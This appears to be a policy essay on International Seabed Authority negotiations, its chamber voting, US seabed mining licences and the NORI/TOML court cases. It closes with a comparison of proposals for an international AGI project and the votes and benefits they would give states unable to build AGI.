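The Council has been working on mining regulations since 2014. It completed a second reading of the full draft in July 2025, but IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep-Sea Mining Code* describes the text as still "heavily bracketed", meaning that it contained many alternative wordings in square brackets. In March 2026, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations*, members discussed 29 of the 32 issues remaining on the Secretariat's list.

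Negotiations continued in July 2026 with a third version of the draft. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records progress on test mining, rules against monopolies and the meaning of "effective control" over a sponsored company. After several unproductive sessions on whether to define control in legal or economic terms, delegates moved closer to agreement by asking who actually controls a company.

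The remaining disagreements include some of the most important questions in the draft:

- how to share the revenue, and how to compensate countries that mine the same metals on land;
- whether miners should pay for environmental damage that nobody can yet measure;
- what rights nearby coastal states should have;
- whether the Council must adopt the detailed standards and guidelines together with the regulations;
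- whether the regulations should cover only nodules, or sulphides and crusts as well.

The last of these concerns what the regulations cover, which shows how far the Council is from finishing. Pradeep Singh of the Oceano Azul Foundation, a marine conservation group, told Mongabay that most countries thought they were drafting rules for nodules, while some thought the rules were for everything. He added that nobody had said the Council was ready to adopt them in 2026. Members considered and rejected an extra meeting in October. They asked for written proposals by 1 October 2026 and will resume on 8 March 2027.

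Some of this delay is deliberate. In August 2024, 32 states wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause on deep-sea mining, according to ABC News' *International Seabed Authority elects new secretary general amid concerns over deep-sea mining*. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted 46 by the end of July 2026, about a quarter of the Authority's members. They are far too few to pass anything in the Assembly, but any one of them on the Council can block the regulations.

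In *Kingston’s Disappointment Should Not Extinguish Our Hope for the Deep Ocean*, James Alix Michel (2026), a former president of Seychelles, argues for a pause on mining because states should not risk irreversible damage to ecosystems they have barely begun to map. He cites a finding that 62 per cent of the mollusc species known only from hydrothermal vents are at risk of extinction. This is a strong argument against mining sulphides, which form around vents, but it has little bearing on nodules, which lie on open plains and which companies are likely to mine first. His broader point about how little is known applies to both. Supporters of mining reply that it would do much less damage than mining on land and would supply metals for renewable energy and defence.

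Blocking the regulations is a risky way to get a pause on mining. The two-year rule stays in place, so a company could apply to mine without detailed environmental rules, and its plan would benefit from the presumption in paragraph 11. A formal moratorium would be safer for its supporters, but they would have to get it through the same Council. States that want strict rules therefore have some reason to finish the regulations, even if they would prefer no mining.

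### Sponsors, metal exporters and supporters of a pause

The 1994 Agreement puts all developing states that do not have a seat in one of the small chambers into a single voting group, although these states have at least three different interests in seabed mining, and some have more than one.

Nauru, Tonga, the Cook Islands, Kiribati, Jamaica and Singapore sponsor contractors and can expect payments if mining begins. In July 2026 Nauru asked for rules based on results and for more resources for the Commission, whose workload would grow once mining started. China, which votes as a consumer, warned against endlessly expanding the list of standards that must be ready before companies can apply. Sponsors differ on how fast to move. Tonga welcomed the contract extensions but said significant work remained on the standards.

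Countries that export the same metals from land have the opposite economic interest. The African Group has concentrated on bringing into operation the Economic Planning Commission, which would study how seabed mining affects these countries. The Legal and Technical Commission performs the Economic Planning Commission's functions until the Council decides otherwise or approves the first mine. If the Council waits until it approves the first mine, the Economic Planning Commission will start work too late to advise on whether to approve it.

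PINA, a Pacific news service, reported in 2025 that many delegations wanted the Economic Planning Commission in operation before the Council approved any mine, while others thought this premature and worried about the cost. A year later the Council had a draft decision on how to elect the Commission's members, but it could not reach consensus and put the matter off until 2027, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 24 July 2026* (2026). South Africa, speaking for the African Group, expressed "profound regret" at the repeated deferral. The treaty already provides for this modest institution, but the African Group has not been able to get it started despite having the most seats on the Council.

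Both rich and poor countries support a pause on mining. France backs one while sponsoring two exploration contracts. The Pacific islands are split, with seven nations supporting a pause and four sponsoring contractors. In July 2026, Vanuatu asked the Assembly to discuss whether there is enough scientific evidence to make decisions about mining. It also plans further work on how mining might affect tuna. Michel admits that his country has banned seabed mining in its waters but has not joined the international call for a pause.

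Some countries' positions serve both environmental and economic purposes. Chile, a leading copper exporter, has pressed for stronger protection of the marine environment, but a pause on seabed mining would also protect its copper from new competition. It is hard to tell from the outside how much each reason matters to Chile.

These divisions matter because the developing chamber needs 11 of its 20 members to block an ordinary proposal and, if all 20 vote, 11 to help reject a plan of work. If the chamber splits ten to ten, it cannot block a proposal, and the Council cannot reject a plan of work.

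The African Group comes closest to being a reliable bloc, since South Africa regularly speaks for all its members. But South Africa sits in the exporters' chamber, which leaves nine African votes in the developing-country chamber. The group needs two more votes for a majority there, and these must come from Asian, Pacific, Latin American or Caribbean states, several of which sponsor mining.

The July 2026 elections will not make the chamber more united. The Assembly filled 11 of the chamber's seats for terms beginning in 2027. Four of the winners, Jamaica, Nauru, Singapore and Tonga, sponsor contractors, and a fifth, Indonesia, mines more nickel on land than any other country. Nauru has agreed to hand its seat to Fiji for 2029 and 2030. Fiji has called for a moratorium, so the seat could pass from one side of the dispute to the other mid-term.

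The single chamber was not necessarily a mistake for the developing states. Separate chambers for sponsors and metal exporters would have given each camp its own veto, but would also have made it easier for outsiders to divide them. The single chamber works well for developing states only when most of them agree, as they do on keeping the Authority's exclusive control over the Area.

### Consensus and what it gives small states

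The Authority does not publish a count of the Council's votes, and there is no known formal Council vote on a plan of work. In July 2026 the Council extended the three contracts, adopted a budget and agreed on its next steps by consensus. When the Council could not reach consensus on the Economic Planning Commission, it postponed the decision without a vote. The Assembly then elected 18 Council members by acclamation, after the groups had agreed on the nominations among themselves.

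The voting rules could still influence these results. A state that knows it lacks the votes to reject a plan has no reason to call for a vote, and a state that knows it would lose may accept a compromise. But outsiders cannot measure this influence, and the Council is not allowed to vote on the mining regulations.

The Assembly did vote in August 2024, when it elected Leticia Carvalho of Brazil as Secretary-General by 79 votes to 34 over Michael Lodge, who was seeking another term. Each member had one vote, so the smallest counted as much as China or Germany. The majority could replace the head of the organisation, but this did not give it control over mining, because the Secretary-General can neither approve a plan of work nor adopt regulations.

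The same session also showed how consensus can stop a proposal. Chile proposed that the Assembly begin a dialogue towards a general policy on protecting the marine environment. China, Saudi Arabia and the African Group objected that the draft was unclear and that the matter belonged to the Council. Chile's representative believed that most members supported him, but he withdrew the proposal because the Assembly was working by consensus. Many of the developing states that opposed him were defending the Council's authority against the Assembly's, even though no small chamber can block their majority in the Assembly.

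Consensus lets a small state on the Council delay almost anything. This is most useful to states that want things to stay as they are. While nobody is mining, those are the states that oppose mining and the states that export metals also found on the seabed. It is much less useful to a state that wants the Authority to create something, such as a compensation system, a working Enterprise or a set of mining rules.

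A state must also be present to object. In July 2026, 33 of the 36 Council members attended, but only 85 member states, about half the total, came to the Assembly. The trust fund that helps experts from developing countries attend the Legal and Technical Commission and the Finance Committee is repeatedly overdrawn. Delegates also settled several Council decisions in long closed meetings, then adopted them without public debate in the last hour of the session.

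Under Article 184 of the Convention, a member that owes at least two full years' contributions loses its vote unless the Assembly makes an exception. The Finance Committee reported in July that 49 members, more than a quarter of the total, were at least two years behind. If the Authority applied the rule strictly, these members could be unable to vote. Losing their votes would make little difference while the Assembly decides by consensus, but it could change the result of another contested election.

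## United States licensing outside the Authority

The developing states gave up much of Part XI in 1994 so that the industrial states would join the Convention. Almost all of those states have since joined. The main exception is the United States, whose government has been preparing since April 2025 to license mining in the Area under American law.

### Who joined after 1994

The Convention had 61 ratifications in July 1994, all but three from developing countries. By July 2026, after Kyrgyzstan and Cambodia ratified, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted 172 member states in the Authority. The European Union is also a member.

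The Agreement was aimed mainly at the nine Western-aligned countries whose companies had invested in nodules. Eight of them are now parties to the Convention.

| Country | Vote on the Convention in 1982 | Became a party |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Abstained (as West Germany) | 1994 |
| Italy | Abstained | 1995 |
| France | In favour | 1996 |
| Japan | In favour | 1996 |
| Netherlands | Abstained | 1996 |
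| United Kingdom | Abstained | 1997 |
| Belgium | Abstained | 1998 |
| Canada | In favour | 2003 |
| United States | Against | Not a party |

None of the nine ratified the Convention in the twelve years before the Agreement, but six did in the three years after it. Russia, South Korea, China and India also joined between 1995 and 1997. The timing does not prove that the Agreement persuaded them, because the Convention entered into force in November 1994, which would have attracted some states anyway. More than half of the members that have joined since mid-1994 are developing countries, which the Agreement was not designed to win over. But Britain said in 1994 that the Agreement met its objections, so the Agreement's influence on Britain's decision is hard to doubt.

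President Clinton sent the Law of the Sea Convention and the 1994 Agreement to the US Senate in October 1994. Approval requires two-thirds of the senators voting. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval in 2004 and again in 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on the treaties. In 2012, 34 of the 100 senators declared their opposition, just enough to block approval. Other countries still fill the Council seat that the negotiators intended for the United States.

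### The executive order and the permit process

In late March 2025, as a Council meeting was ending, delegates learned that The Metals Company planned to apply for permission to mine under American law. The Canadian company owns the contractors that Nauru and Tonga sponsor. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's Secretary-General, replied that any unilateral mining "would constitute a violation of international law".

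On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order titled "Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources". According to *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the order directs federal agencies to make seabed mining easier under domestic law, including in areas beyond any state's jurisdiction. The stated aims are a secure supply of metals and less dependence on rival countries.

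Part of the order concerns the United States' own continental shelf, where the Authority has no role. In November 2026 the government awarded its first exploration leases for deep-sea mining there to a company that bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). Environmental groups oppose those leases too, but the leases do not cover any of the seabed designated as the common heritage of mankind.

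For the Area, the administration relies on the 1980 Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, under which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) licenses American companies. In January 2026 NOAA changed its rules so that a company can apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, with one environmental impact statement for both. *NOAA finalizes changes to deep seabed mining regulations*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the most important of the changes. The rules cover nodules but not sulphides or crusts.

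An application under the new procedure goes through four steps.

1. NOAA checks that it contains the required information and publishes a notice, which opens 60 days of public comment and leads to a hearing.
2. NOAA certifies the application.
3. NOAA publishes a draft environmental impact statement, takes comments and completes it.
4. NOAA decides whether to issue the licence and permit.

The Metals Company has applied through an American subsidiary, The Metals Company USA, for two areas in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone.

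| | USA-A | USA-B |
|---|---|---|
| Permission sought | Exploration and mining | Exploration |
| Area | About 65,000 square kilometres | About 122,000 square kilometres |
| Progress in 2026 | Filed on 22 January; notice published in August | Impact statement under way |

The company has greatly enlarged its mining plans. Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* puts the area of the company's first application for a mining permit, in April 2025, at roughly 25,000 square kilometres. Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA EIS Process Begins for TMC USA's USA-B Nodule Exploration License* reports that the company estimates USA-B alone holds 1.02 billion tonnes of nodules. Together the two areas are larger than the roughly 150,000 square kilometres that the Authority originally allotted to the company's two contractors, NORI and TOML.

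Antsygina's *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* notes that the American applications overlap substantially with the areas NORI and TOML hold under their contracts. Applications made outside the Convention also cover sites reserved for the Enterprise. Eden Charles, the Enterprise's interim Director-General, told the Council in July 2026 that Arvid Pardo and everyone else who had written the common heritage into law "will be turning in their graves" if those sites are compromised.

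The American delegate, attending as an observer, replied to such criticism that NOAA had only announced that it had received applications and had not approved any. The delegate also invited comments from abroad. On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA over its certification of one of the company's exploration applications, the first under the Act since Trump returned to office. In its statement *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs, accuses the agency of withholding the studies that the public needed to comment.

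The Metals Company said on 9 November that it expected NOAA to decide on the combined licence and permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA had not announced a decision by early December.

### The Authority's inquiry

The Authority has no contract with the American applicant, The Metals Company USA, and no power over the American government. Antsygina points out that the Authority can act only through its own members and contractors. Two of those contractors, NORI and TOML, have the same parent company as the applicant.

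In July 2025 the Council asked the Secretary-General to collect information from contractors at risk of breaching their contracts. It told the Legal and Technical Commission to look especially for direct or indirect actions that broke the duty to respect the "multilateral legal framework" of the Convention and the 1994 Agreement. Carvalho wrote to all 21 contractors on 15 January 2026. NORI applied to the Authority for a five-year extension of its contract on 19 January, and its sister company filed the combined application in the United States on 22 January.

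All 21 contractors answered that they had nothing to report. NORI added that the Council's decision was unlawful and that the Secretary-General had no power to monitor contractors. In March the Commission singled out NORI and TOML for "specific attention". ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), an order of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, reproduces the questions put to NORI:

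- Had it done anything, or did it plan to, that might help someone appropriate part of the Area outside the Convention?
- Had it acted, or did it plan to act, inconsistently with its exclusive rights under its contract?
- Did any of this include sharing data from its exploration work with outsiders?

The last question may be the hardest for the company. Greenpeace told the Council that the American applications used resource and environmental data collected by the two contractors. It argued that the data could hardly have come from anywhere else, because only those contractors had the right to explore the sites.

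NORI had until 31 May to reply. On 21 April it asked the Commission to explain the legal basis for its questions and the procedure it would follow. Three weeks later, the Commission's chair said that she could not respond alone and that the Commission was not in session. NORI and TOML then took the Authority to court.

### NORI and TOML v. the Authority

The two companies filed their cases with the Tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber on 5 June 2026. In 2011 the Chamber had given an advisory opinion on sponsoring states, but these were the first disputes brought before it. The companies asked it to rule that the Authority had denied them a fair procedure, and to issue temporary orders until it ruled.

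Nauru (Naoero in recent official documents) asked to speak as NORI's sponsor. The Authority wanted the judges to consider Nauru's participation only after dealing with the temporary orders, but the judges refused and gave Nauru's vice-president 30 minutes to speak. Nauru, a small developing state, was therefore taking part in a case that its contractor had brought against the Authority, which is meant to protect developing states' interests.

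The Authority argued that Article 189 of the Convention prevents the judges from reviewing how it uses its discretion. The judges agreed that they could not decide whether a contractor had complied or deserved an extension. But they held that due process was a separate matter that they could review, and that NORI's claim to a fair procedure was plausible. The Authority had promised to handle the extension fairly and separately from the inquiry, which the judges thought helped but did not answer all of NORI's concerns.

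The Seabed Disputes Chamber's unanimous order of 18 July gave NORI much less than it had requested (ITLOS, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry*, 2026).

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| NORI: suspend the inquiry | Refused |
| NORI: block any findings or reports from it | Refused |
| NORI: keep the inquiry from harming its application for an extension | Not granted in those terms; the Authority must follow due process in both procedures |
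| NORI: prevent the Authority from aggravating the dispute | Granted, and binding on NORI too |
| The Authority: reject all of NORI's requests | Refused |
| The Authority: make the companies pay its costs | Refused; each side pays its own |

The judges also required the Authority to explain its procedure and its questions well enough for NORI to give a meaningful answer. They issued a similar order in TOML's case.

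Both sides could welcome parts of the orders. The Metals Company (2026) called them an important development for the rule of law, and PINA reports that Nauru's government described them as a unanimous decision in NORI's favour. The International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* stresses that the orders do not prejudge the merits. Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, takes the middle view that the judges left the Authority's supervisory role intact but set conditions on how it carries out the inquiry.

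Antsygina thinks the companies won the first round, because every contractor can now go to court over an unfair procedure. She takes seriously the suggestion by Greenpeace's Louisa Casson that the litigation is a "distraction tactic", but thinks the companies were both defending their rights and seeking leverage. Her account is fairer than either side's. A contractor that could lose its contract deserves to know what it is accused of, even if the Authority's suspicions turn out to be right.

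One passage in the order may eventually help the Authority more than the procedural rulings help the companies. The judges wrote that a contractor "acquires no independent legal title to the resources of the Area" and may do only what the Convention, the Authority's rules and its contract allow. NORI therefore cannot treat its site as property to pass on to a sister company. Whether it has tried to do so is a question for the merits stage.

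The companies' strongest defence is that NORI, TOML and the American applicant are legally separate. Company law normally respects that separation, and sister companies are linked only through their parent. Judge Kittichaisaree noted in a declaration that the court could examine at the merits stage whether the arrangement misuses separate legal personality. If it does not, a parent company can keep its contracts with the Authority through one subsidiary while another applies to mine the same seabed without the Authority's permission.

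### The extension of NORI's contract

NORI's contract was due to expire on 22 July 2026. On 29 June, at NORI's request, the president of the Seabed Disputes Chamber told both sides to avoid any step that might interfere with the coming order. The Authority's lawyers then advised the Commission to stop considering the contract's extension, and NORI had to argue that the instruction did not prevent an approval. The Commission decided in early July to go ahead, partly because letting the contract lapse would probably have caused another dispute.

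The Council approved the extension on 20 July, two days after the court's order. Its decision does not mention the inquiry. France, Germany, Spain and several others said that their approval did not limit what the Authority could do about any later findings. Costa Rica and Chile wanted a contractor's record of good faith to count in such decisions. The African Group said that the approval did not resolve the questions behind the inquiry, and that the inquiry was not proof of wrongdoing.

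The Council was probably right on the law to grant NORI an extension. Extensions are nearly automatic for a contractor that meets the conditions, and the Commission had found that NORI met them. Without a finding against the company, a refusal would have been hard to defend in a court that had just insisted on due process. But the decision lets The Metals Company pursue American permits while keeping its place in the Authority's system. Greenpeace objected that the Council had missed its chance to respond to unilateral mining, and correctly noted that the judges had not ordered an extension.

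The Authority can still suspend or end a contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations, but it is unlikely to do so soon. The Council gave the Commission until the end of its session in mid-2027 to provide the companies with the information they had requested, while The Metals Company expected its American permit by mid-December 2026. TOML's contract expires on 11 January 2027, so the Council will have to consider the same question again.

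Members also considered asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside the Convention. At the July 2026 Assembly they agreed that the situation was grave and that the Authority alone had the right to control mining in the Area, but they could not agree to send the request. Malta will lead work on possible questions before the next session. Article 191 allows the Assembly to request an opinion on legal questions within its activities, and developing states are numerous enough to win a vote there. They have not yet tested whether they would vote together, because the Assembly usually decides by consensus.

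### Whether the 1994 concessions paid off

The Agreement achieved most of what its supporters wanted on membership. All seven of the United States' partners in the 1984 understanding on avoiding overlapping licences now belong to the Authority. Article 137 of the Convention requires every party to refuse recognition to claims made outside the Convention. This could matter even to a company with an American permit, because it also needs ships, processing plants and buyers. According to Greenpeace, the Swiss-Dutch company Allseas has agreed to provide The Metals Company USA with technology and infrastructure. Switzerland and the Netherlands are both parties, so their governments may be able to put pressure on a project outside the Authority's control. Neither would have had any duty to try if the Convention had kept its 1994 membership. But the isolation of the United States has not stopped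 it from processing applications, and that isolation will have little effect if other governments let their companies take part.

Others see the Agreement as a set of concessions made in advance to secure United States participation, which never came. No clause restores the 1982 terms if the United States stays out. A company mining with only an American permit would also pay the Authority no royalties, although it would take minerals that the Convention assigns to mankind as a whole.

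This criticism is convincing about the United States but not about the industrial states as a group. The developing states knew that the Agreement could enter into force without the United States. Refusing to change Part XI would not have protected them from American licences, because Congress had passed its statute two years before the Convention existed, and it would have left them with support from fewer industrial countries.

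A narrower complaint, that developing states gave up some powers for the sake of a country that did not join, is harder to answer. Canada, France and Japan had voted for the 1982 text, including compulsory technology transfer and the Review Conference. They might have joined for smaller concessions than the United States demanded, particularly once metal prices had fallen and the Convention was about to enter into force.

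The remaining explanation is that American politics kept the United States out, regardless of the treaty's terms. Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama all supported joining, and Oxman matched each of the 1982 objections to a change made in 1994. Some opponents still attack provisions that the Agreement repealed, including the forced sale of technology, so improving the text cannot satisfy them.

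Some American opponents do object to the treaty's text, because they reject any international body that controls access to the seabed and collects payments from miners. The Agreement kept both features, and a treaty without them would not have recognisably applied the common heritage principle. On this view, probably no bargain could have won the support of both the Group of 77 and at least 67 senators. Senate opposition does not explain the executive order of 2025, however. The United States could have stayed outside the Convention without taking any action, but the administration chose to license mines in the Area because it wanted the metals.

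Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between these explanations.

- Other governments' treatment of an American permit would show how much their membership is worth. If they stop their companies from equipping the mine or buying its metals, the Agreement will have given the Authority real protection. If they look away, it will have gained members without gaining much control.
- Investors' behaviour would show whether a miner still needs the Authority's approval. The Metals Company's shares rose 13 per cent on the morning it announced the expected date of NOAA's decision, so some investors clearly value an American permit. But NORI also went to court to protect its position with the Authority, which suggests that its owner does not regard that permit as a full substitute.
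- Negotiating records from Paris, Tokyo, Bonn and London could reveal which concessions those governments required before they would ratify. Any that only Washington insisted on would support the view that developing states overpaid.
- A vote in the US Senate would be the most direct test of the political explanation, especially if senators gave their reasons. Opposition based on provisions still in force would point to the text, while opposition to clauses repealed in 1994 would point to politics.

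## What proposals for an international AGI project offer states that cannot build it

An international AGI project would be a joint effort by several governments to build AGI under shared oversight, usually with a ban on building it anywhere else. No such project exists yet. Most states could contribute little to one because they lack the chips, data centres, specialists and money. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States, and that only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries have internet access. It also cites a forecast that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027. States that can contribute so little would have to rely mainly on what the project's founders choose to offer them.

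### Three kinds of benefit

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides what the leading AI countries could share into three kinds.

| Kind | Examples | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Computing power, data, training for engineers, details of how companies train models | A country can build systems for its own languages and needs | Each resource is of limited use without the others, and sharing them may help rivals or criminals |
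| Access to systems | Apps, online connections for software developers, models that anyone can download | The country does not have to pay for development | Users need electricity, devices and an internet connection |
| Money | Cash payments, company shares, a development fund | The recipient can spend it on anything | Companies and their shareholders may resist |

Even cheap access can be expensive for poor countries. In January 2025, a year's subscription to ChatGPT at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries.

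Money is the most flexible of the three, but a state that wants to depend less on foreign technology needs development resources. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing can increase dependence. The provider may break its promise, forbid the recipient to develop competing models, or use the benefit to win concessions on other matters. A country that had planned around the benefit could then be more vulnerable than if it had never received it. A provider can cut off an online service overnight but cannot easily take back a model that people have already downloaded.

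### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed design is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that its author describes as work in progress. The design is based on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network in the 1960s.

The project would have nine founding countries. Five are the United States and its closest intelligence partners: Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The others are Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which host essential parts of the chip supply chain. Other countries could join later by buying equity. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Forethought concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the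 only feasible way to give more than one country a say.

Votes are in proportion to equity.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 per cent | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15 per cent | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10 per cent, free of charge | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23 per cent | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

The free equity may not carry votes, because the draft treaty attached to the plan lists influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership.

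Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include releasing a model, setting limits on the values that developers build into it, amending the treaty and ruling on whether a non-member is in good standing. The founders together hold 67 per cent. Even if governments bought every share on sale and the free equity carried votes, the other states together would hold 33 per cent, just short of the third needed to block a major decision, so they would have influence only when the founders disagreed.

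The plan's main text also requires six of the nine founders to agree to a major decision, but the draft treaty omits this condition. Without it, the United States might be able to make major decisions alone. Suppose companies bought all the shares on sale, the free equity carried no votes, and only voting shares counted. The United States would then hold 52 of the remaining 67 percentage points, or 78 per cent of the votes, which is enough to amend the treaty.

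A country would need to hold more than 1 per cent of the total investment to get a seat on the board of governors. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the members invested that much, a seat would cost over $10 billion, about a quarter of Ghana's annual national income in 2015 to 2017. The board would have room for about 25 governments besides the founders, or fewer if companies bought many of the shares.

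Selling votes at a fixed price tends to favour rich countries, because the price is a smaller share of their income. In a study of more than 60 international organisations, Druschke and Nievas (2026) found that voting power in the International Monetary Fund costs low-income countries 26 times as much as high-income countries, relative to the size of their economies. High-income countries hold 70 per cent of the Fund's votes.

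Non-members fare better on benefits than on votes. A country is in good standing if it has not attacked the members and has not trained a model with more than 10^27 computing operations without permission. It receives:

- cheap but restricted access to the project's models;
- the right to trade in AI products;
- a commitment that nobody will use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty;
- part of the free equity, and so of the profits;
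- a "fair share" of any resources that AI makes valuable, which the draft does not define.

Countries that are not in good standing receive none of this and lose all AI-related trade.

Half of the free equity is divided equally among countries and the other half by population. If 180 countries shared it and the project distributed $100 billion in profits, Ghana would receive about $50 million, or less than $2 per person, and Niue about $28 million, or over $17,000 per person. Niue's share would be far larger than under the Authority's simplest formula for sharing seabed revenue, which gave Niue $3.77 out of $100 million.

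The package is generous compared with anything the Authority has been able to offer, if the project is profitable and keeps its promises. It includes access and money but few development resources, since only members may buy advanced chips. Recipient states could also lose it, because the members decide who is in good standing and the draft has no appeal procedure.

### Renegotiation after AGI

These terms would be temporary. The draft treaty requires a permanent arrangement within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. It does not specify who would negotiate the arrangement or what majority would adopt it.

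The Intelsat precedent is encouraging for outside states. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of Intelsat's votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. It had promised to renegotiate in return for a quick agreement on terms that favoured it. The new terms, which took effect in 1973, capped its share at 40 per cent and created an assembly in which every country had one vote. Poor countries also gained from a rule against charging different customers different prices, because when competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, it had to cut them everywhere.

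AGI could make later renegotiation much harder for outside states. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. Outside states would then be asking for better terms from a project that no longer needed their cooperation. Forethought favors waiting because it expects people to design better institutions after more thought and with help from advanced AI. That is a good reason to leave the details open, but it does not explain why outside states should wait for a guaranteed place in the negotiations.

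### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) bases its model on private companies instead of a treaty. One or more companies would develop AGI under the laws of a host country, probably the United States, and investors around the world could buy shares. Foreign governments could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The host would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell.

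A share of the profits would not necessarily bring an equal share of the votes. Bostrom describes, for example, three classes of share with one, ten and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class, while the others might be open only to citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI. If 90 of every 100 shares had one vote each and the other ten had 1,000 each, a country that owned 20 of the one-vote shares would receive a fifth of the profits and cast 0.2 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but the model does not guarantee this.

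Governments would have some influence without owning shares. They could regulate AI products in their own markets, lobby the host government, or sue in American courts if the company had a legal duty to serve the public and neglected it. As a last resort, a government could seize any of the company's data centres on its territory. These powers are most useful to countries with large markets or data centres.

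A state that owned no shares would have no claim to the profits. Bostrom suggests that charities and public funds could invest on behalf of people too poor to buy shares, and that taxes and foreign aid would spread some of the gains. He admits that people in lower-income countries would have very little influence, but asks what the realistic alternative is. A project owned by the American government would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population.

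Bostrom supports this with the Gini scale, on which a higher score means more inequality. Global share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. This is a fair argument against nationalisation, but private ownership would still do little for poor countries, because most foreign shareholders are well off. The comparison also assumes that ownership of AGI companies would be spread as widely as share ownership in general, although founders and early investors often keep large stakes. Bostrom is not strongly committed to the proposal and describes today's AI industry as a partial version of it.

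### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single, highly secure facility with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Its member states would prohibit all other training runs above a limit, initially 10^24 computing operations. They would enforce the ban through cloud computing companies and restrict exports of AI chips to non-member countries.

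MAGIC would be open to every state, and all members would share the benefits "equitably". The first benefits would be scientific results, such as new medical treatments. These are relatively easy to share because giving the same knowledge to one more country costs almost nothing. Later, if the researchers could build general-purpose systems safely, members would also share the economic gains.

The proposal is only a few pages long and leaves out the provisions that would matter most to weak members. It promises them meaningful influence over AI development but includes no voting rule, no formula for dividing the gains, and no procedure for changing the terms. The Convention's promise of equitable sharing was similarly vague.

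### The designs compared

| Design | Votes | Benefits for states that cannot build AGI | Who can change the terms later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | In proportion to equity, with 52 per cent for the United States | In good standing: access to models, AI trade, a share of 10 per cent of the equity and a promise to respect sovereignty | Holders of two-thirds of the votes, plus six of the nine founders in the main text; renegotiation after AGI |
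| Open global investment | In proportion to shares, with more votes for some classes | Dividends for those that buy shares; otherwise taxes, aid and charity | Shareholders under company law, and the host government through legislation |
| MAGIC | Not specified | Members share scientific results and later economic gains; non-members face limits on chips | Not specified |

None of these designs uses chambers like those of the Authority's Council or treats AGI as the common heritage of mankind, and no other published design appears to. The closest equivalent to a chamber is Forethought's requirement that six of the nine founders agree to major decisions, which would protect America's allies but not states outside the founding group.

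Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) describes the Authority's chambers and attributes the absence of the United States to the lack of weighted voting. This is too simple, since three presidents supported joining and the main obstacle was the Senate.

### Why the designers limit outside votes

The main reason for limiting other countries' control is that the United States could probably build AGI without a treaty, so it is unlikely to join a project that they control. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that most of the benefits of an international project come from giving other countries influence over a small number of decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day. If those countries press for more influence, the United States could build AGI alone. Bostrom similarly argues against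 a project run by the United Nations because he thinks current power-holders and potential funders would have little reason to support it.

Speed is another concern. The United States negotiated Intelsat's first agreement with a small group because that was quicker, and expected to persuade developing countries afterwards. Bostrom doubts that international organisations, which are often slow, could run a competitive AGI project. A treaty among nearly 200 states could also take many years.

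The designers also worry about security. A stolen model could let a hostile state or criminal group build something dangerous, and a larger project has more people who might leak it. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that including more countries may make MAGIC less secure. They propose letting many countries join the ban and share the benefits while restricting access to the most advanced research. This seems right, but it also weakens security as an argument against giving more countries votes, because a government can vote on how to divide profits without seeing the model.

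Forethought objects to giving each country one vote because about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The objection is reasonable, but the proposed alternative does not allocate votes by population either, since it would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes with about 4 per cent of the world's people.

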